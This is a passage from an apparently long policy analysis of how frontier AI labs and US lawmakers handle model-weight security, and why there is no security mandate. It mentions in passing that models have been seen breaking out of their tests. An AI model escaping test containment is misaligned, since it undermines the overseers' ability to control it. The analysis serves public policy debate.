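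DeepMind can also accept a model secured below the recommended level. One permitted reason is that the model's security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar abilities. If a competitor guarded its automated researcher at SL3, DeepMind could judge SL3 adequate for its own.

### Anthropic's two sets of plans

Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. By 2025, Anthropic's policy had an exception. If a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic wrote in a passage quoted by AI Lab Watch, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did so, it would also press the US government to regulate.

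In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to separate what it would do by itself from what it thought every lab should do. The version that took effect in July 2026 recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds. The first is a model that could stand in for the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The second is either a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or automation roughly doubling the rate of AI progress.

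Anthropic's plans for itself are more modest. At the weapons threshold, it will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which doesn't cover states that specifically target the company. At the research threshold, it will complete "moonshot" research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, but it doesn't commit to reaching SL4.

Anthropic's reason is that one careful lab can't make the industry safe. It argues that if that lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument applies to any safety measure that delays a lab, so Anthropic can use it without estimating how much SL4 would slow research. The company admits that the situation hasn't arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

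In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic should at least be trying very hard to meet the standard it recommends to everyone. He says Anthropic's list of recommendations for the industry is supposed to describe what would keep people safe, so by the company's own reasoning anything less is presumably not enough. Anthropic replies in part that it will set an example and lobby for the standard, but it won't promise to meet it regardless of what others do.

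One advantage of the division is that Anthropic has now more or less stated what security it would adopt if it had no competitors. AI Lab Watch had asked labs to do this so that the public could see how much competition was weakening their security. It had expected the answer to be SL5, however.

#### When Anthropic would wait

Anthropic has also promised to delay development in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. It will delay development for as long as necessary to get one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

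This promise may lapse before Anthropic reaches SL4. If Anthropic were six months ahead of its competitors and considered any lead above two months significant, it could wait for four months. *AI Security Priorities* estimated that labs need two to three years to reach SL4, so Anthropic would have to do nearly all of the work before the promise applied.

If instead every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match them and delay its own work until it does. But it needs strong evidence of what the others are doing, which it concedes it often won't have. A government inspector could supply that evidence even without the power to punish anyone.

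Anthropic also argues that how much security labs need depends on who is outside the agreement. Labs bound by a credible safety regime would not need to defend their weights against one another. If China joined and the regime worked, American labs might need less protection, though they would still have to keep out other states. Such an agreement could therefore reduce the slowdown, an option that the usual choice between a mandate and no mandate leaves out.

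#### Limits set for other reasons

Labs sometimes limit security for reasons that have little to do with competition or research speed. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic stopped requiring the standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it by tricking a model than by stealing one. AI Lab Watch suspects that Anthropic made the change because it couldn't meet the old standard.

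### What OpenAI may adjust

Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a competitor develops or releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

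The clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it, as Fortune (2025) reported. A slowdown alone wouldn't be enough to trigger it, though, and its conditions would be hard to meet for weight security. OpenAI would need to know how well a competitor guarded its weights, which outsiders usually can't find out. Relaxing OpenAI's own security would also add to the risk unless thieves could already get an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

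OpenAI's bigger advantage is its loose security standard. AI Lab Watch considers the "High" standard too vague to check and guesses that it amounts to SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI left the "Critical" standard for later, and in 2025 it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Two weeks later, when OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical, it still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. The rewrite may change both the competition clause and the security standard.

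### Laws and orders that touched weight security

US lawmakers and officials have several times come close to requiring labs to secure model weights. Their texts either left the required level of security vague or covered only some of the places where labs keep weights.

#### California

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed the most direct duty. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable measures against unauthorised access. Those measures had to reflect the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled and patient attackers, many of whom work for states. The bill did not specify a RAND security level, so regulators and courts would have had to decide whether "reasonable" meant something like SL3 or SL4.

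Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener in August 2024. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competitiveness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out large and expensive models without considering how risky their use was, and said this could give the public a false sense of security.

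Both men objected to a bill that also covered safety plans, emergency shutdowns and legal liability, and neither based his objection on the duty to protect weights. The defeat of SB 1047 is therefore poor evidence that lawmakers thought securing weights would slow research too much.

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. The requirement is binding, but each developer chooses its own level of security. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its security practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for AI models.

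#### The diffusion rule and the defence act

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 treated the weights of the most advanced closed models as a controlled export. Companies would have needed permission to send them to many countries, and data centres abroad would have had to meet security conditions. The rule would have added few requirements for labs that kept their weights in the United States.

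In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Nvidia had attacked the rule too, and had an obvious interest because it also limited sales of advanced chips. The dispute was mainly about who could buy American chips and hardly touched on whether guarding weights would slow researchers.

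Congress took another approach in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI systems it buys, including their model weights, and to apply those requirements to contractors. They are supposed to address theft, among other risks. A lab can avoid them by refusing defence work, but it would lose a large customer. Because labs can opt out, the act is weaker than a general mandate and was probably easier to pass.

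#### The White House in 2026

In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It reportedly rules out mandatory licensing, and officials reportedly shortened a proposed window for government access to models from 90 days to 30. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating potential risks. OpenAI wanted a civilian body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to do it.

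The access window and the choice of agency concern testing, so neither would directly make weights harder to steal. But the choice of agency could matter later, because Congress would have to make the same choice before assigning anyone to inspect weight security. An intelligence agency knows more about foreign spies, while a civilian agency may find it easier to win the labs' trust and publish what it learns.

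On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who finds weak security can't force a lab to improve.

Two proposals in Congress would go further on testing. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require labs to submit new models to independent evaluators. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also working on a bill to let the commerce secretary test models before release. OpenAI reportedly supports both.

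### The claim that rules would help China

According to InfoCom, Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that China could then get ahead, and his AI adviser David Sacks agrees. Sacks also thinks that fears of AI threatening human existence are exaggerated. If he is right, a slowdown would risk letting China get ahead and bring very little benefit.

Vice President JD Vance also worried, in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, that if America paused and China didn't, Americans could end up dependent on Chinese AI. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be disastrous for the American lead.

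Altman was talking about releases, and the other three about the pace of AI in general. Their reasoning would also apply to strict security, because a mandate that slows American labs would shorten the American lead if Chinese labs kept working at full speed. But someone who opposes a pause because of China can consistently support a security mandate, since security slows research rather than stopping it and also protects the results.

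The argument also contains two beliefs about China that support opposite conclusions. If China is close behind, a slowdown is harder to justify because the US lead is short. But a China determined to win is also more likely to try to steal the weights, which makes security easier to justify. An official who holds both beliefs can't decide whether security is worth the slowdown just by citing the race.

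For example, suppose a lab is six months ahead and a theft would cut its lead to one month. If perfect security slowed its research by 10% for two years, the lab would lose 2.4 months, compared with five from a theft, so the security is worthwhile if the chance of theft without it is above 48%. An official who thinks China would steal almost anything it could should put the chance well above that, while one who thinks China will mostly catch up through its own research should put it lower. Neither Trump nor Sacks appears to have given an estimate.

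### Labs that now ask for rules

OpenAI's position has changed since Kwon's letter. In June 2026 it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for a federal law. The plan would turn recent state laws, including SB 53, into a national standard, an approach that the Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls "reverse federalism". It would also strengthen CAISI and prepare other parts of government for AI-related threats.

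The proposal covers the theft of weights. According to a press report reposted on longform.social, it includes cybersecurity protections for unreleased weights, a yearly independent audit and mandatory reports of unauthorised access to sensitive weights. Shreeya Deshpande, an analyst at the research firm Everest Group, called the proposal "a credible middle path between voluntary commitments and licensing" and said it would depend on CAISI's technical capacity.

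Mandatory reports would be useful even if the law set no security level. A few years of reports could show how often attackers get near the weights, which would help estimate the chance of theft. They would still miss thefts that labs fail to notice, which are likely the work of the best spies.

#### Turning lab policies into law

In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than the June proposal. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he wants the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to become mandatory, and that auditors, government agencies and international bodies would enforce them. Until labs share a safety standard, he hopes for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace".

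A law from Congress making the labs' current policies binding word for word would do less for weight security than it sounds. DeepMind's SL4 would remain a recommendation, Anthropic would have to reach SL4 only under certain conditions, and OpenAI could still adjust its requirements. To bind the labs more firmly, legislators would have to delete the conditions about competitors. A law covering every American lab would make those conditions mostly unnecessary, but legislators would still have to decide what to do about competitors abroad.

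Pachocki also said that a reason to keep moving fast is that defenders will need much smarter models to protect themselves against AI attacks. The same reasoning could support exempting defensive research from strict security, but a model that is good at defence is usually good at attack too, and a thief would want it for both.

OpenAI's blog posts that month also called for international standards, partly to solve "collective action problems", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A standard that included Chinese labs would answer the objection about China, if anyone could check that those labs followed it.

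#### Security for everyone who holds the weights

OpenAI made its broadest statement on security in October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It wrote that governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control, and that the same duty should apply to companies that host models, businesses that offer them to customers, and users.

Including hosting companies matters for securing weights because a lab may keep copies of a released model in data centres that other firms run, and a thief needs only one copy. A mandate that bound only the developer could leave those copies less secure. Extending it to hosting companies would burden more firms, but most of them do no frontier research, so it need not slow research much.

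A duty to secure systems could mean anything from SL2 to SL5. OpenAI could therefore support such a duty and still oppose the strictest measures, so its support is weak evidence of how much slowdown it would accept.

#### The cost argument in reverse

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They said that pausing the company's most capable models in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and used this to argue for common standards that would keep careful developers from losing ground to rivals, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

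A slowdown can therefore be used to support opposite conclusions. Kwon cited slower innovation as a reason to reject a state law, while Altman and Brockman cited a slowdown that OpenAI had already suffered as a reason to make everyone follow the same rules. They differed partly in which competitor they had in mind, since common American standards wouldn't bind a Chinese lab.

The November proposal might not produce strict security, because its first threshold would depend mainly on whether a lab can monitor its models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play. Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had presented proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier development.

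Labs may also need a law to slow down together without breaking US competition rules. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks, and InfoCom reports that lawyers warned such cooperation could break those rules. A court might treat an agreement to slow down as an agreement to restrict output. Amodei suggested an exemption from the rules, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought none was necessary. A government mandate would avoid most of this risk, because the labs would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

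#### Advocates of military-grade security

The strongest demands for security come from outside the labs. Aschenbrenner, Harris and Nevo all want better protection than the labs now provide. Nevo's plan for government-built SL5 facilities is the easiest to reconcile with Trump's position, because it would not slow any lab until the government decided that the threat justified the slowdown.

### What each side stands to gain

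OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all sell access to their models. An SL5 mandate could keep their best models behind an air gap, which would reduce their sales as well as slow their research. A law based on what they already do would affect both much less. It could also replace a growing number of different state laws with one set of rules. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* presents this as an aim.

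Leading labs could gain from stricter rules too, if smaller competitors found them harder to follow. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued in September that the leaders' calls for safety could help them preserve their advantage and write the rules for everyone else. His company would benefit from lighter rules, but his objection has some merit, because a fixed cost such as a shielded building takes up a larger share of a small company's budget.

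A mandate that applied only to the most capable models would reduce this problem. Anthropic similarly asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A narrow mandate would also fit the purpose of weight security, because a spy has little reason to steal a model that is worse than one anyone can download.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its October proposal, in which it asks governments to give people who defend computer systems access to advanced AI, a product it sells. Security companies such as Irregular would gain customers from a strict mandate. Chip makers could charge for secure hardware, although Nvidia has opposed controls that reduce its sales.

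Investors in open-weight models have the opposite interest. A16z argues that America should stop relying on secrecy, and a rule that forced developers to keep their most capable weights private would hurt the companies a16z supports. Both sides therefore have money at stake. That is a reason to check their figures, but the labs have published almost none for the slowdown.

### Why there is no mandate

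Labs are reluctant to adopt strict security alone in large part because they expect it to slow their research. DeepMind cites harm to innovation, and Anthropic says that if one lab stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Both statements come from official policies that guide the companies' decisions, so they are better evidence of the labs' thinking than speeches about China.

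Concern about research speed explains less about why the government hasn't acted. If it were the main obstacle, Congress could have started with measures that hardly slow research. Anthropic wrote that its rules for changing code hadn't significantly reduced engineering speed. SL3 would stop many criminals and some spies, but none of the federal texts described above requires even that level of security from every frontier lab.

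Opponents have also used this argument against rules that would slow research very little. Alexander estimates that the main safety bills would shorten the American lead by days. If politicians react the same way to losing days as to losing months, the size of the slowdown probably doesn't decide their position, and a better measurement of it might change fewer minds than its supporters hope.

Distrust of regulation seems to be at least as important. Trump reportedly objects to slowing AI at all, and his administration has preferred voluntary commitments. Newsom, a Democrat who later signed SB 53, vetoed the stricter SB 1047 because he thought it aimed at the wrong models. Companies have also shaped the outcome. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and two years later proposed a federal law close to rules it already had to follow, though this doesn't show how much its lobbying changed.

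Doubts about the government's competence give legislators another reason to wait. Anyone inspecting weight security would need to understand both AI research and the methods of foreign spies, and the White House and OpenAI disagree even about which agency should evaluate models. The government has also had repeated security failures of its own at Los Alamos.

Lawmakers also have little to write into a law yet. The SL5 standard is a draft with major questions unanswered, and no lab could meet SL5 today. The public has seen models break out of their tests but has not seen a confirmed theft of frontier weights. Unsurprisingly, then, the 2026 bills concentrate on evaluating models.

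The research slowdown is therefore probably a secondary reason why there is no mandate yet. This judgement is based on public statements, and private lobbying could have been different. The slowdown would matter much more if Congress proposed requiring SL4 or SL5 by a deadline. Labs would then have to say which measures they couldn't work under, and if DeepMind wanted an exemption, it would have to estimate how much innovation it would lose.
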